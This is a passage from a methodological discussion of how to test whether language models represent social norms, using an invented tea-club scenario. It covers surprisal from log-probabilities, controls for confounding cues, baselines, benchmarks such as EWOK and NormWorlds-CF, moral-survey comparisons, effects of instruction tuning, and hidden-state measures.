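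Every version of the scenario should also be repeated with "left" and "right" exchanged, because "right" also means "correct", which could make thanks seem more fitting. In some versions, Mira should pass the bowl in the required direction. If "scolded" becomes more probable even when she follows the rule, the model is responding to the rule rather than the breach.

One family is also only one example. A usable test would need dozens of families covering different groups and practices, because any story may have an oddity that its writer missed.

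### Where to measure

A researcher could measure surprise at the act itself, here the word "right" in "passed the bowl to the right". Salvador, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Genes, culture, and neural sensitivity to norm violations*, did the equivalent with people. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp while American and Japanese students saw 102 combinations of a picture of a setting followed by a word for a behavior. Behaviors that violated a norm produced a stronger N400, a brain response that usually accompanies unexpected words. The N400 did not differ reliably between weak and strong violations (p = 0.633). The students also had to rate how much each behavior violated the norm, so they were looking for violations.

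A language model's surprisal at the act mostly reflects how common the act is, as with speeding. Another problem is that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the text, even a random one, as Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do*. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about the color of mangoes makes "Promotion" a more probable answer. The probability of such a word is usually very low at first, and an earlier mention can multiply it by 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models the researchers tested.

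In the tea club stories, "left" appears twice before the act and "right" does not appear at all, so a model's tendency to repeat earlier words makes "right" more surprising whatever the rule is. This bias is the same in all four contexts, so it should largely cancel when a researcher compares them. It would not cancel if one context mentioned "left" more often than another.

Niu and colleagues also found that false statements, such as "bananas are green inside", increased copying more than true ones. Strange norms might also increase copying. If a story says that guests must insult the cooking, "insult" may become more probable simply because the sentence is unexpected.

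The others' reaction is a better place to measure, because "thanked" and "scolded" appear nowhere earlier in the story. Related words such as "thanks" and "scolding" should be left out too. Thanking someone for passing a bowl is natural, so "thanked" will probably have the higher probability in every context. The test should therefore measure how far the balance between the two words shifts when the rule changes.

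A scenario can also end with a judging word, as in "What Mira did was wrong" or "What Mira did was fine". This has much the same weakness as asking the model directly, so it is most useful as a second measurement to compare with the predicted reaction.

### The guest and the broken arm

Changing a single word in a story can serve the same purpose as a modulation trial. If the text reads "Mira is a guest, and the rules apply only to members", the rule, the habit and the act are unchanged, but Mira has not broken the rule. A model that represents who the norm applies to should no longer make "scolded" more probable when passing left is required.

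However, people are usually polite to guests, so the word "guest" might lower the probability of "scolded" on its own. The control is a second version in which the rules apply only to guests, so a guest who passes right breaks the rule and a member does not. If "scolded" is less probable for the guest than for the member in both versions, the model is responding to the word "guest".

In a hint trial, the extra sentence is "Her left arm is broken and in a sling", which gives Mira a reason to pass the bowl to the right. But people might also hesitate to scold anyone with a broken arm out of sympathy, so in a matched version, her right arm is broken instead. That injury is just as unfortunate but does not explain why she passed the bowl to the right, so only the left-arm version should remove most of the scolding.

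The sling matters because the others have to know about the injury. The infants in the sticker experiment likewise expected unequal rewards only when the experimenter could see who had worked. Another version could hide the injury under a coat. The model's input would still include the explanation, but the others would not know about the injury, so "scolded" should become more probable again.

Being a guest and having a broken arm should both reduce scolding, but for different reasons. To tell them apart, the researcher could also measure whether Mira apologizes. An apology would make sense from a member with a broken arm, who has something to explain, but not from a guest, who is exempt.

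A model can fail a hint trial because it cannot represent the explanation. Infants explained the apparent violation with the tall rabbits by supposing that there were two identical objects. The model in *X-VoE* (2023), a physics benchmark, could not explain violations this way because it needed to be told which object was which. For the tea club, it is worth checking separately whether the model predicts that someone with a broken left arm will have trouble passing a bowl to the left.

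### Cues and their controls

The table lists the main low-level cues in such stories and a control for each.

| Cue | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency and length | "Thanked" is more common than "scolded", and a model may split a rarer word into several tokens | Compare the same two words across contexts, then repeat with other pairs, such as "praised" and "criticized" |
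| Emotional tone | An unpleasant story may make any unpleasant word more probable | Match the tone of the contexts, and add a misfortune that breaks no rule, such as Mira burning her tongue |
| Rule words | "Must" or "required" may suggest trouble wherever it appears | Use the word in every context, moving it to an irrelevant rule when the relevant act is optional |
| Copying | Words already in the story become more probable | Keep the measured words out of the context |
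| Sentence order | The model may rely mostly on the last thing it read | Put the habit before the rule in half of the stories |
| Famous vignettes | The model may have read the story and its ending in training | Invent the practice and keep the items offline until after the test |

The strongest evidence about rule words comes from Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars" and asked models whether the result expressed an obligation. GPT-4o answered yes for 2 per cent of the plain sentences and 98 per cent of those with an added word. Averaged over the models, "must" had the strongest effect on everyday sentences and "have to" the weakest.

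The added words also influenced the 100 people who rated a sample of the sentences, but much less. Their average obligation rating for everyday sentences rose from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. GPT-4o also missed obligations that sentences implied without a rule word. It counted only 6 per cent of sentences about people's roles, such as one about a waitress politely taking orders, as deontic, although people rated these sentences 3.11 on average.

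The result depends partly on what the question means. "I must play with the boy's cars" grammatically expresses an obligation, even if nobody would take it seriously. When the question was whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o's yes answers for everyday sentences fell to nearly zero, with or without the added rule word, though some other models still answered yes more often with it. In 110 stories where something such as a family emergency interfered with an obligation, rule words made little difference to whether models said the person still had to comply.

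Park and colleagues reduced the bias by giving models four labeled examples and asking them to reason. On everyday sentences with a rule word, this cut the average share of yes answers from 88 to 28 per cent. This remedy suits questions better than surprisal measurements, which are meant to show what the model predicts without coaching. None of these experiments measured surprisal, so the bias may be weaker there, but putting "required" in every context removes the need to know how strong it is.

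Famous vignettes are harder to control for, because a new story can still follow an old format. Psychologists have long tested whether children understand false beliefs by telling them that someone moved an object while its owner was away. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers about such stories change when the text names a mental state. To help find out why, the paper suggests training models on text without the standard test formats, which most researchers cannot do with a large model.

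Stories about norms also usually follow a pattern in which someone breaks a rule mentioned earlier and gets into trouble. A model that had learned this pattern could predict a scolding without working out whether Mira had broken the rule. Every context in the tea club stories states exactly one requirement, so the pattern makes a scolding equally likely in all of them.

### Baselines that see only the surface

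A writer can miss a cue, so it is worth running the items through a baseline, a simple program that uses only surface features. One kind of baseline counts how often each word appears and ignores word order. Another uses data on which words tend to occur together in a large collection of text. It represents each word as a vector, with similar vectors for words that appear near similar words, and measures how close the context is to each possible ending.

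Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, used such a baseline to check a large test of basic concepts. Each item has two contexts, C₁ and C₂, and two target sentences, T₁ and T₂. For example, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left (C₁) or right (C₂). The piano is then on Ali's right (T₁) or left (T₂). To get full marks, a model must satisfy both

P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁),

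where P(T₁ | C₁) is the probability of the first target after the first context. The test compares each target only with itself in a different context, so a model gains nothing from a target that is common in general.

The design alone does not remove associations between a context and a target. In one item about social interactions, someone is being polite or rude to another person, and the target describes them as respecting or insulting that person. A model could match "polite" with "respecting" and "rude" with "insulting" without understanding either. The 20 models did best on social interactions, averaging 86 per cent, as one would expect if such associations helped. But people also found these items the easiest, so the score alone does not show whether the models relied on associations.

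On all 4,374 items, the best model scored 80 per cent and people scored 95. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show what current models can do. The baseline scored only 39 per cent, below the 50 expected from guessing. One likely reason is that in many items the two contexts differ only in who does what to whom, such as who pays whose salary. Both contexts contain the same words, so the baseline scores them equally and gets no credit.

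Simple association therefore cannot solve the test. But the baseline's accuracy on different parts of the test predicted the models' accuracy, though not people's. Association evidently still affected the models' results, even though they did far better than association alone would allow. Researchers testing for norms should therefore check both that the baseline fails overall and whether the model does better on items that are easier for the baseline.

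If a baseline gets the tea club items right, the items contain a surface cue. A model that also gets them right may represent the norm, but its success is no evidence that it does. The writer should rewrite or discard those items. A baseline's failure rules out only the cues it can detect.

The four tea club contexts contain the same words, so a baseline that ignores word order must give them the same score and fail. That failure doesn't show whether subtler cues would work. A baseline that uses short phrases is a more demanding test, because after training on similar stories it might learn that "left is required" followed by "to the right" usually leads to "scolded". The writer can make this harder by rephrasing the rule, for example as "nobody may pass the bowl to the right" or "the bowl has to travel clockwise".

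Another simple check is to delete parts of the story. Suppose the researcher removes the sentence in which Mira passes the bowl. If "scolded" is still more probable when passing left is required, the model can predict the scolding without the breach.

Ivanova and colleagues also generated five versions of their test with different names, objects and places. These changes should make no difference, but the accuracy of two of the models varied by seven percentage points between versions. The same framework can also replace the names of ordinary objects with made-up words such as "florp". The tea club scenario should likewise use several names and drinks, and perhaps replace "bowl" with a made-up word.

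### Computing the right answer from rules

As rules and exceptions accumulate, the writer of a scenario may no longer be sure who has broken which rule. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this by first writing each item as a small program containing facts, rules, priorities between rules and a question. A solver applies the rules to derive the answer and the reasons for it. The program also generates the English text, but the answer doesn't depend on how anyone reads that text.

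In one example, Alice is an apprentice on an emergency rescue. Apprentices may not enter the archive, but anyone on an emergency rescue may, and the rescue rule takes priority, so Alice may enter. Without the emergency, she may not enter. If the emergency stays but neither rule has priority, the conflict is unresolved. Adding an irrelevant fact does not change whether she may enter.

The benchmark applies four kinds of edit to each of 270 such worlds, which gives 1,080 pairs. The edits reorder the text, change a decisive fact, change a priority or add a distraction. For the tea club, the writer could reorder the sentences, turn Mira from a member into a guest, add a safety rule that overrides the passing rule when someone is injured, or mention that the tea comes from Assam. Running the solver would then show which edits should change the verdict.

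Zhang also found that a model can give correct verdicts without understanding. A small language model trained only on answers gave the right verdict every time, but it never produced a completely correct response when it had to reject a wrong verdict and identify the error. The score of zero exaggerates the gap, because the model had not been trained on that task and did get some parts right. Still, when there are only a few possible verdicts, a model can learn to choose the right one from shallow cues. The choice between "thanked" and "scolded" is even narrower, so the whole pattern of answers across contexts matters more than any single answer.

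A solver can establish that Mira broke a rule, but not how the others will react. The writer could add a rule that the club scolds offenders, but then the model could find the answer in the text. The writer therefore has to ask people how the others would react.

### Checking that models and people follow the story

If a model loses track of who did what in a scenario, its responses cannot show what it knows about norms. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) included a check for this in their study of false beliefs, *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. In one of their stories, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The main test compares the probabilities a model assigns to "garage" and "fridge" after "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers then tested models on the facts of such stories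 with unfinished sentences such as "The person who moved the shovel to the van was".

Olmo2 13b, a fairly small open model, generally learned to report where an object was before it learned to predict beliefs about it, as one would expect. It could also identify who had moved the object, but it could not reliably identify who had put it in its original location and tended to name the other character. When the sentence contained the word "thinks", the model even predicted that the character who had moved the object would believe it was still in the old place.

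The model did fairly well on some questions about false beliefs while failing questions about facts that the answers should depend on, so its success is less likely to have come from a coherent understanding of the story. The same reasoning applies to norms. A model that fails the factual checks and shows no response to the rule may have failed to follow the story. If it fails the checks but still responds as predicted, the researcher should look for a cue that the controls missed.

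The checks need controls too. Rivière and colleagues mentioned both locations twice in every story, so that repetition favoured neither, and varied which one came first and last. For the tea club, one check could be "The direction in which Mira sent the bowl was", followed by "right" or "left". "Left" appears more often in the story, so copying the more frequent word gives the wrong answer. Another could be "Under the club's rules, skipping the washing-up is", followed by "allowed" or "forbidden". This tests whether the model has understood the club's rules without mentioning the rule that Mira may have broken.

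Researchers also need to check how human readers understand the stories. Meng and colleagues started with 120 sets of stories and kept the 90 that best fitted the design. Before the experiment, 68 people rated how plausible each version was, and 96 others rated its morality and emotional effect. During the experiment, readers answered simple factual questions after about half of the stories and got 97 per cent right.

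Collecting plausibility and morality ratings separately was useful, even though they were correlated (0.49). Morality ratings helped explain a late brain response even after the researchers controlled for plausibility, but plausibility ratings added nothing reliable once the researchers controlled for morality. A researcher could use both kinds of ratings for the tea club stories to test which better predicts a model's surprisal.

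For the tea club, one group of volunteers could estimate how many members out of a hundred would pass the bowl to the right. Other groups could judge whether Mira broke a rule, how unpleasant the story is, and whether the other members would thank or scold her. If people do not expect a scolding in the "required, rare" context, a model should not be penalized for failing to predict one.

However, people's answers are not always right. In one item from Ivanova and colleagues, a bakery is north of someone who then turns around, and many people wrongly accepted that the bakery was now to the south. Researchers should therefore use the solver to determine whether Mira broke the rule, and the volunteers' answers to predict what reaction to expect.

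## Measuring surprise from log-probabilities

Once the stories are ready, the researcher gives one to the model up to "The others" and reads off the probability of each possible next word. Surprisal turns a probability into a score:

S(w | c) = −log₂ P(w | c),

where w is the word and c is everything that comes before it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means that the word is half as probable. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10. If one word's surprisal is 3 bits higher than another's, the model considers it eight times less probable.

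The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add up. For a string of N tokens,

S(w₁ … w_N | c) = −Σ log₂ P(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

### Length, tokens and competing words

Every token adds some surprisal, so long strings look more surprising than short ones. A common correction is to divide the total surprisal by the number of tokens. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) did this in *Shades of Zero* when comparing the surprisal of phrases of different lengths.

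Averaging surprisal over tokens can mislead when a model splits a single word. In an invented example, a model splits "scolded" into "sc", with a surprisal of 10 bits, and "olded", with a surprisal of 0.2 bits because hardly anything else could follow. The word's surprisal is 10.2 bits, but the average per token is 5.1, which makes "scolded" look more than thirty times as probable as it is. In the tea club example, adding up the surprisals of each word's tokens is safer.

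The start and end of the scored text also matter. Many models treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one, so Katz includes the space, as in ordinary text. Hu, Sosa and Ullman added a period to each phrase, because "washing your hair with applause" makes sense if the next words are "playing on a speaker". "The others thanked" could also continue with "the host" instead of "her", so a researcher who scores the verb alone can then check that scoring the whole ending, "thanked her." or "scolded her.", gives the same result.

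A harder problem is that different wordings compete for probability. Katz gives the example of a model dividing its probability between "Paris" and "PARIS", which are the same answer. The members of a tea club could scold Mira, criticize her, rebuke her or glare at her, and a model that strongly expects disapproval might still give each verb a low probability. One solution is to choose several verbs for each reaction before the test and add up their probabilities:

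S(disapproval) = −log₂ [P(scolded) + P(criticized) + P(rebuked)].

If each verb has a probability of one in sixteen, or 4 bits, the surprisal of disapproval is about 2.4 bits.

The researcher should also report the combined probability of the chosen words. In their study of games, Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a comparison if either assigned the possible answers less than 80 per cent of its probability on average. That limit is too strict for stories, which can continue in many ways. But if "thanked" and "scolded" together receive only one millionth of the probability, their relative probability is weak evidence of what the model expects.

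### Scoring the tea club

The table gives invented scores, in bits, for the stories in which Mira passes the bowl to the right. The gap is the surprisal of "thanked" minus the surprisal of "scolded", so a positive gap means "scolded" is more probable. The last column gives the gaps for a second imaginary model, which tracks only what members usually do.

| Context | "Thanked" | "Scolded" | Gap | Gap if the model tracks only habit |
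|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required, common | 9.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Required, rare | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Optional, common | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Optional, rare | 6.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

The obligation effect is the average gap when passing left is required minus the average gap when it is optional:

(4.0 + 3.0)/2 − (0.5 − 0.5)/2 = 3.5 bits.

The frequency effect is the average gap when passing left is common minus the average gap when it is rare:

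(4.0 + 0.5)/2 − (3.0 − 0.5)/2 = 1.0 bit.

For this model, the rule multiplies the odds of a scolding rather than thanks by about 11, while the habit doubles them. The model that tracks habit has a frequency effect of 3.0 bits and an obligation effect of zero. If the researcher had used only the "required, common" and "optional, rare" contexts, the gap would have differed between them by 4.5 bits for the first model and 3.0 bits for the second, and both models would have seemed to represent the rule.

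If the general tendency to thank people lowered all four gaps by 5 bits, they would all be negative, but the obligation effect would still be 3.5 bits and the frequency effect 1.0 bits.

The researcher can also check whether the rule has a larger effect when the habit is common than when it is rare. Here, the rule adds 3.5 bits of surprise in both cases. A model with a good grasp of social norms might show a smaller obligation effect in the "rare" contexts, because people may not enforce a rule that few follow.

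In the stories where Mira passes the bowl to the left, she breaks no rule, so the obligation effect should disappear or turn negative.

With dozens of story families, the researcher calculates both effects for each family and looks at the spread as well as the average. An average of 3.5 bits is much more convincing if most families are close to it than if half are at 0 and half at 7. Hu, Sosa and Ullman used a regression that predicts surprisal from the type of event and the frequency of the words, with a separate baseline for each item. The same method would suit the tea club story and others like it.

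### Why grammar is an easier case

The most developed argument for comparing probabilities in this way is about grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from the idea that the probability of a string depends on what someone wants to say and on whether they say it grammatically:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m),

where the sum runs over every message m and both values of g, which is 1 if the speaker follows the grammar and 0 if the speaker makes an error. P(m) is the probability that anyone would want to express the message at all.

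Let s be the correct way to express a message and s′ a version with one error. Suppose that speakers make errors with a small probability ε, and that K different errors are possible. Leaving out the small contributions of other messages, the framework gives

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) P(m) and P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε)(ε/K) P(m).

Dividing the correct sentence's probability by the faulty one's gives K/ε, because the message's probability cancels out. With invented values of 0.01 for ε and 10 for K, the correct sentence is a thousand times as probable as the faulty one, or about 10 bits less surprising, whether the message is ordinary or bizarre.

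If the two sentences express different messages, P(m) no longer cancels and can outweigh the effect of grammaticality. For example, GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People seldom write about several moons, so P(m) is lower for the grammatical sentence.

Hu and colleagues tested the framework's three predictions on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. One prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because the sentences share a message. They were, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning.

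Another prediction is that the difference in log-probability within a pair is larger when people see a larger difference in acceptability. This was true in both languages. The relationship should also be weaker for pairs that are less similar in meaning, but the researchers found clear evidence of that only in English.

The remaining prediction is that probability should be poor at separating unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because their messages vary so much. When the researchers drew one sentence of each kind at random, the grammatical one scored higher at most about 75 per cent of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency. Within pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80 per cent of the time, a smaller improvement than the theory might suggest.

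In this framework, a norm violation changes the message rather than introducing an error. "Mira passed the bowl to the left" and "Mira passed the bowl to the right" are both grammatical but report different events, so the ratio of their probabilities is roughly P(m₁)/P(m₂), which cancels in a test of grammar. This ratio depends on how often people do each thing, how often writers mention it and possibly on the norm, and a single ratio cannot show how much each contributes. A closer pair would not help, because a report of a violation and a report of compliance can never have the same message.

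The tea club stories avoid this problem by keeping the string fixed while the context changes the norm. To see what this comparison measures, it helps to divide a word's log-probability into three parts:

log P(w | c) = a(w) + b(c) + r(w, c).

Here a(w) reflects how common the word is, b(c) reflects how strongly the context favors any of the measured reactions, and r(w, c) is the remainder, the fit between this particular word and this context. Subtracting one word's score from the other's in the same context removes b, and comparing the result across contexts removes a, leaving only r. Since r can still reflect habit, emotional tone and word association as well as the norm, how well the comparison isolates the norm depends on how well the stories control for the other three.

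### What probabilities can and cannot separate

Research on event knowledge gives some idea of how strong a signal to expect. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested five models on 1,215 sentence pairs. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a possible event, such as a teacher buying a laptop, than to an impossible one, such as a laptop buying a teacher. They were less consistent at favoring a likely event over an unlikely but possible one, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, though they still did better than chance.

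Norm violations are more like unlikely events (the boy tutored the nanny) than impossible ones (the laptop bought the teacher), so we should expect a weaker signal when testing norms. The models in that study date from 2018 to 2023, and newer ones may do better. Kauf and colleagues also found that scores stayed fairly stable when they made a sentence passive, but less so when they replaced its words with synonyms, which is another reason to measure several verbs of thanks and disapproval.

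To test finer distinctions among things that never happen, Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote 70 phrases such as "chilling a drink using" and gave each a probable ending ("ice"), an improbable one ("snow"), an impossible one ("fire") and an inconceivable one ("yesterday"). Average surprisal rose in that order in all five neural models they tested, and the differences remained after they controlled for the frequency of the endings. A program that counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the neural models had learned more than which words follow each other.

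When people were asked to classify the same phrases, they mostly distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones. But their likelihood ratings barely differed, averaging 5.0 for impossible events and 4.2 for inconceivable ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Surprisal can therefore separate events that people consider about equally unlikely.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman leave open whether the inconceivable is a separate category in people's minds or an extreme case of the improbable. Similarly, a model may assign higher surprise to forbidden acts than to optional ones without representing them as a different kind of act. Lepori and colleagues found that difference vectors, which are directions calculated from a model's hidden states, distinguish categories such as the improbable and the inconceivable better than probabilities do.

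*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* poses a more direct challenge. The experiment used 50 ordinary sentences, such as one about John craving a glass of cold water, and changed their endings in four ways.

| Ending | What changed | Effect on surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| "cold beer" | A less frequent phrase | No reliable change in any of the eight models |
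| "water cold" | The word order is ungrammatical | A clear rise in all eight |
| "cold tears" | An odd thing to want | About the same rise as bad grammar in seven models, a larger one in the eighth |
| "cold laptops" | Something nobody can drink | A larger rise than bad grammar in all eight |

A rise in surprisal therefore does not reveal its cause. The paper concludes that probabilities are not a reliable measure of grammatical knowledge.

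Earlier critics argued that if probability measured grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues reply that applying a threshold to unpaired sentences is the wrong test, because those sentences express different messages. Their reply does not address the experiment with the cold tears, which already compares matched sentences and uses no threshold.

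However, the framework does explain the result, because changing "water" to "tears" replaces a common message with a rare one, which should raise surprisal. The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A difference within a pair can be evidence about grammar if nothing else has changed, but the number alone is not enough to identify what changed. In the tea club example, 3.5 bits is therefore evidence of a represented norm only to the extent that the design has excluded other causes.

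### Moral words and survey answers

Researchers have used log-probabilities to study moral attitudes. In *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024) filled in two sentence templates, "In [country] [topic] is [judgment]" and "People in [country] believe [topic] is [judgment]". They used five opposing pairs of judgments, such as "right" and "wrong" or "ethical" and "unethical". To calculate the moral score, they subtracted the log-probability of the disapproving word from that of the approving word in each pair, then averaged the differences.

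The researchers compared these scores with two international surveys. In the World Values Survey, people in 55 countries rated how justifiable 19 kinds of behavior were, including divorce and cheating on taxes. In a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, people in 39 countries said whether they found each of eight behaviors morally acceptable.

The correlations were mostly weak, and many were negative. They also depended heavily on the choice of words. With the template about what people believe, the scores of BLOOMZ, a small multilingual model, correlated with the World Values Survey at −0.36 when the words were "morally good" and "morally bad", and at 0.30 when they were "ethical" and "unethical". The effect of the words must have varied with the country and topic, because their general frequency shifts every score for a word pair by the same amount and leaves the correlation unchanged.

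In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to larger and more recent models. The table gives some of the correlations.

| Model | World Values Survey | Pew survey |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.04 | −0.04 |
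| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | −0.08 | −0.06 |

Neither model size nor instruction tuning was enough to produce a good match. Mohammadi and colleagues also report much better results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but they got those by asking the model for a number between −1 and 1, and they warn against comparing such ratings directly with log-probabilities.

The scores may not be stable even for a single model. A 2024 paper reported correlations of −0.40 and −0.29 between the base version of GPT-2 and the Pew survey, depending on the template. A 2025 paper reported 0.16 using the same word pairs, templates and survey. The papers handled missing survey answers differently, which might explain part of the change, but a measure that can change sign like this is not yet reliable.

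Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret. The researchers calculated it over topics and countries together, so a model could do well by ranking theft as less justifiable than divorce in every country, even if it captured no differences between countries. The surveys also record what people find justifiable, which is related to a norm but does not show whether anyone enforces it. A sentence that ends in "wrong" also comes close to asking the model for a moral judgment. These studies are therefore more useful as a warning about wording than as evidence about normative world models.

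### Surprisal across a rating scale

Katz's method uses more of the probability distribution than a choice between two words does. The prompt describes a task and a rating scale and ends just before the answer. The method then measures the surprisal of every possible rating. These values form a curve, and the rating at its lowest point is the model's preferred answer.

The shape of the curve shows how certain the model is. To put a number on this, Katz rescales the probabilities of the ratings so that they add up to one and calculates the entropy,

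H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a),

where a runs over the ratings. If one rating has all the probability, the entropy is zero. If five ratings are equally probable, it is about 2.3 bits. For the statement "Students who study more tend to get better grades", the models' curves were fairly flat when the task was to rate how causal it was, as one would expect for a statement that only suggests a cause.

None of Katz's tasks concerned norms, but the method suits sanctions that vary in severity. A researcher could ask the model to rate how strongly the other club members would react to Mira, from 1 for no reaction to 5 for expelling her. An average rating of 3 might mean that the model gives most of the probability to a moderate reaction, or that it splits the probability between no reaction and expulsion, and the curve would show which.

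A low-entropy answer can still be wrong. Katz's smallest model, for example, confidently gave a software bug the lowest possible rating for being technological. Rescaling also hides how much total probability the ratings had beforehand, so that total should be reported too. Because the prompt asks an explicit question, the result is closer to a stated judgment than to a prediction about how a story continues.

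### What instruction tuning does to the measure

A base model's probability for "scolded" is an estimate of how often text like this would continue that way. Instruction tuning changes the probability to reflect what human raters approve of. Shapira and colleagues cite a formula for the result of a common form of this training:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability of response x, r(x) is the reward that training assigns to the response, and β limits how far the tuned model can move from the base model. Bear and colleagues' account of which amounts come to people's minds has the same form.

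The formula suggests that tuning could affect the tea club scores in two ways. If raters dislike unkind stories in general, "scolded" becomes less probable in every context, all four gaps fall by the same amount, and the obligation effect does not change. But if raters prefer stories in which rule-breakers face consequences, "scolded" becomes more probable only where Mira has broken a rule, which would create or enlarge an obligation effect. The model might still represent the norm, but it would have learned it from what raters approve of rather than from how people in stories behave. The formula describes an ideal result for whole responses, so it only roughly predicts how a real model's probability for a single word will change.

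In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, prompt format does not explain why base models predicted multi-round games better than tuned models. Base models won about five times as often as tuned models when both received plain text, and the ratio was about the same when both received the chat format used for tuned models.

The advantage depended on what had already happened in the game. In the first round of the bargaining games, tuned models won 61 comparisons and base models won 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 and tuned models won 4. Tests of norms might show a similar pattern, with a tuned model doing well on a short story with a clear rule and badly on a longer one in which the group has been ignoring the rule for years.

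Base models were also sensitive to how the prompt ended. They gave about 90 per cent of their probability to the possible answers when the prompt ended in a partly completed data record, but less than 10 per cent when it ended in looser wording. A base model can therefore appear to lack knowledge when the prompt only failed to make clear that an answer should come next. An unfinished story avoids most of this problem, because base models are trained to continue text.

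Katz found no consistent advantage in measuring either the base or the tuned version of a model. On a five-point scale, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family rated the metaphorical sentence higher than its literal counterpart in 95 per cent of 30 pairs, and the tuned version did so in 67 per cent. On a nine-point scale, the figures were 70 per cent for the base model and 68 per cent for the tuned version. The tuned version was slightly more accurate at judging whether a statement was causal, at 77 per cent against 74.

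The best plan is to run the untuned and tuned versions on identical plain text, then run the tuned version again in its chat format. If an obligation effect appears only in the tuned model, it still might not come from what raters rewarded, because tuning may also have made the model better at following a story with several rules.

### Which models allow the measurement

Some models return only text, and surprisal cannot be calculated from text alone. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, one whose makers publish its parameters, and read the probability of every token. The log-probability studies described in this section all used open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral.

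Researchers can get log-probabilities from a closed model only if the company's interface returns them. Mohammadi and colleagues said they asked GPT-4o for ratings because OpenAI's chat interface did not provide log-probabilities. Companies can add or remove this feature, and its availability may differ between models from the same company, so researchers need to check the current documentation for the exact model they plan to test.

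An interface may also return log-probabilities for only the most probable tokens. If "scolded" is not on the list, the researcher knows only that it is no more probable than the last token listed, which is not enough to calculate a gap. When Shapira and colleagues chose their 120 pairs, the base versions of closed models were unavailable, so they could compare base and tuned versions only for models with open weights.

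## Measuring responses inside the model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its hidden states as well as its probabilities. The hidden states may help explain why the model assigned a word a low probability.

Researchers can measure how far the model's hidden states move when it reaches the violation. They can also check whether the states contain the information that the act was forbidden, which is called decoding. Finally, they can intervene by changing the states and seeing whether the model's predictions change.

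Only intervention can show that the model uses the information, because a researcher may be able to decode a norm from a hidden state that doesn't affect what the model predicts next. Movement and decoding can therefore support the case for a normative world model but can't establish it.

### How far the state moves

The simplest measure of movement is the average change in the numbers that make up the state:

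U = (1/d) Σ |hᵢ(after) − hᵢ(before)|,

where d is how many numbers the state contains, and "before" and "after" refer to the word being tested. Researchers have compared this measure with the N400, the brain's response to unexpected words.

In *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, Lopopolo and Rabovsky (2024) trained two small networks on the same text, one to predict the next word and the other to work out the event a sentence describes, including who did what to whom. They then compared the networks with brain recordings from 24 people who had read 205 sentences from novels.

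The word network's surprisal and the movement of the event network's state both predicted the N400, and together they predicted it better than either did alone. The two measures were only weakly correlated (0.16), so movement carries information that surprisal does not.

However, language models are trained like the word network. Changes in that network's state also predicted the N400 alongside surprisal, but they did not reliably improve the prediction once the analysis included changes in the event network's state (p = 0.32). Both networks were tiny by current standards. *Meaning in brains and machines* tested a large language model and found that changes in its internal state matched several, but not all, known N400 effects.

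The N400 is also an imperfect standard for measuring surprise. According to *Interindividual differences in predicting words versus sentence meaning*, whether surprisal or movement predicts it better varies from person to person. The N400 is also small for sentences such as "at breakfast, the eggs would eat". Lopopolo and Rabovsky suggest this is because readers briefly take the eggs to be the food. A measure that behaves like the N400 could therefore miss who did what, which often determines whether someone broke a norm.

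A test of norms also has to control for word frequency. Lopopolo and Rabovsky chose not to, because they think that a good theory of the N400 should explain the effect of frequency.

Movement is also harder to define in transformers, the usual design for current language models. The networks in that study carry a single state from word to word, but a transformer computes a separate state for each token, so the distance between neighboring states partly reflects the difference between the two words. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) instead fits a straight line through the states of the preceding words, typically three, extends it by one step and measures the distance from the end of the line to the current word's actual state. This distance helps predict how hard people find a word to process, even after accounting for surprisal.

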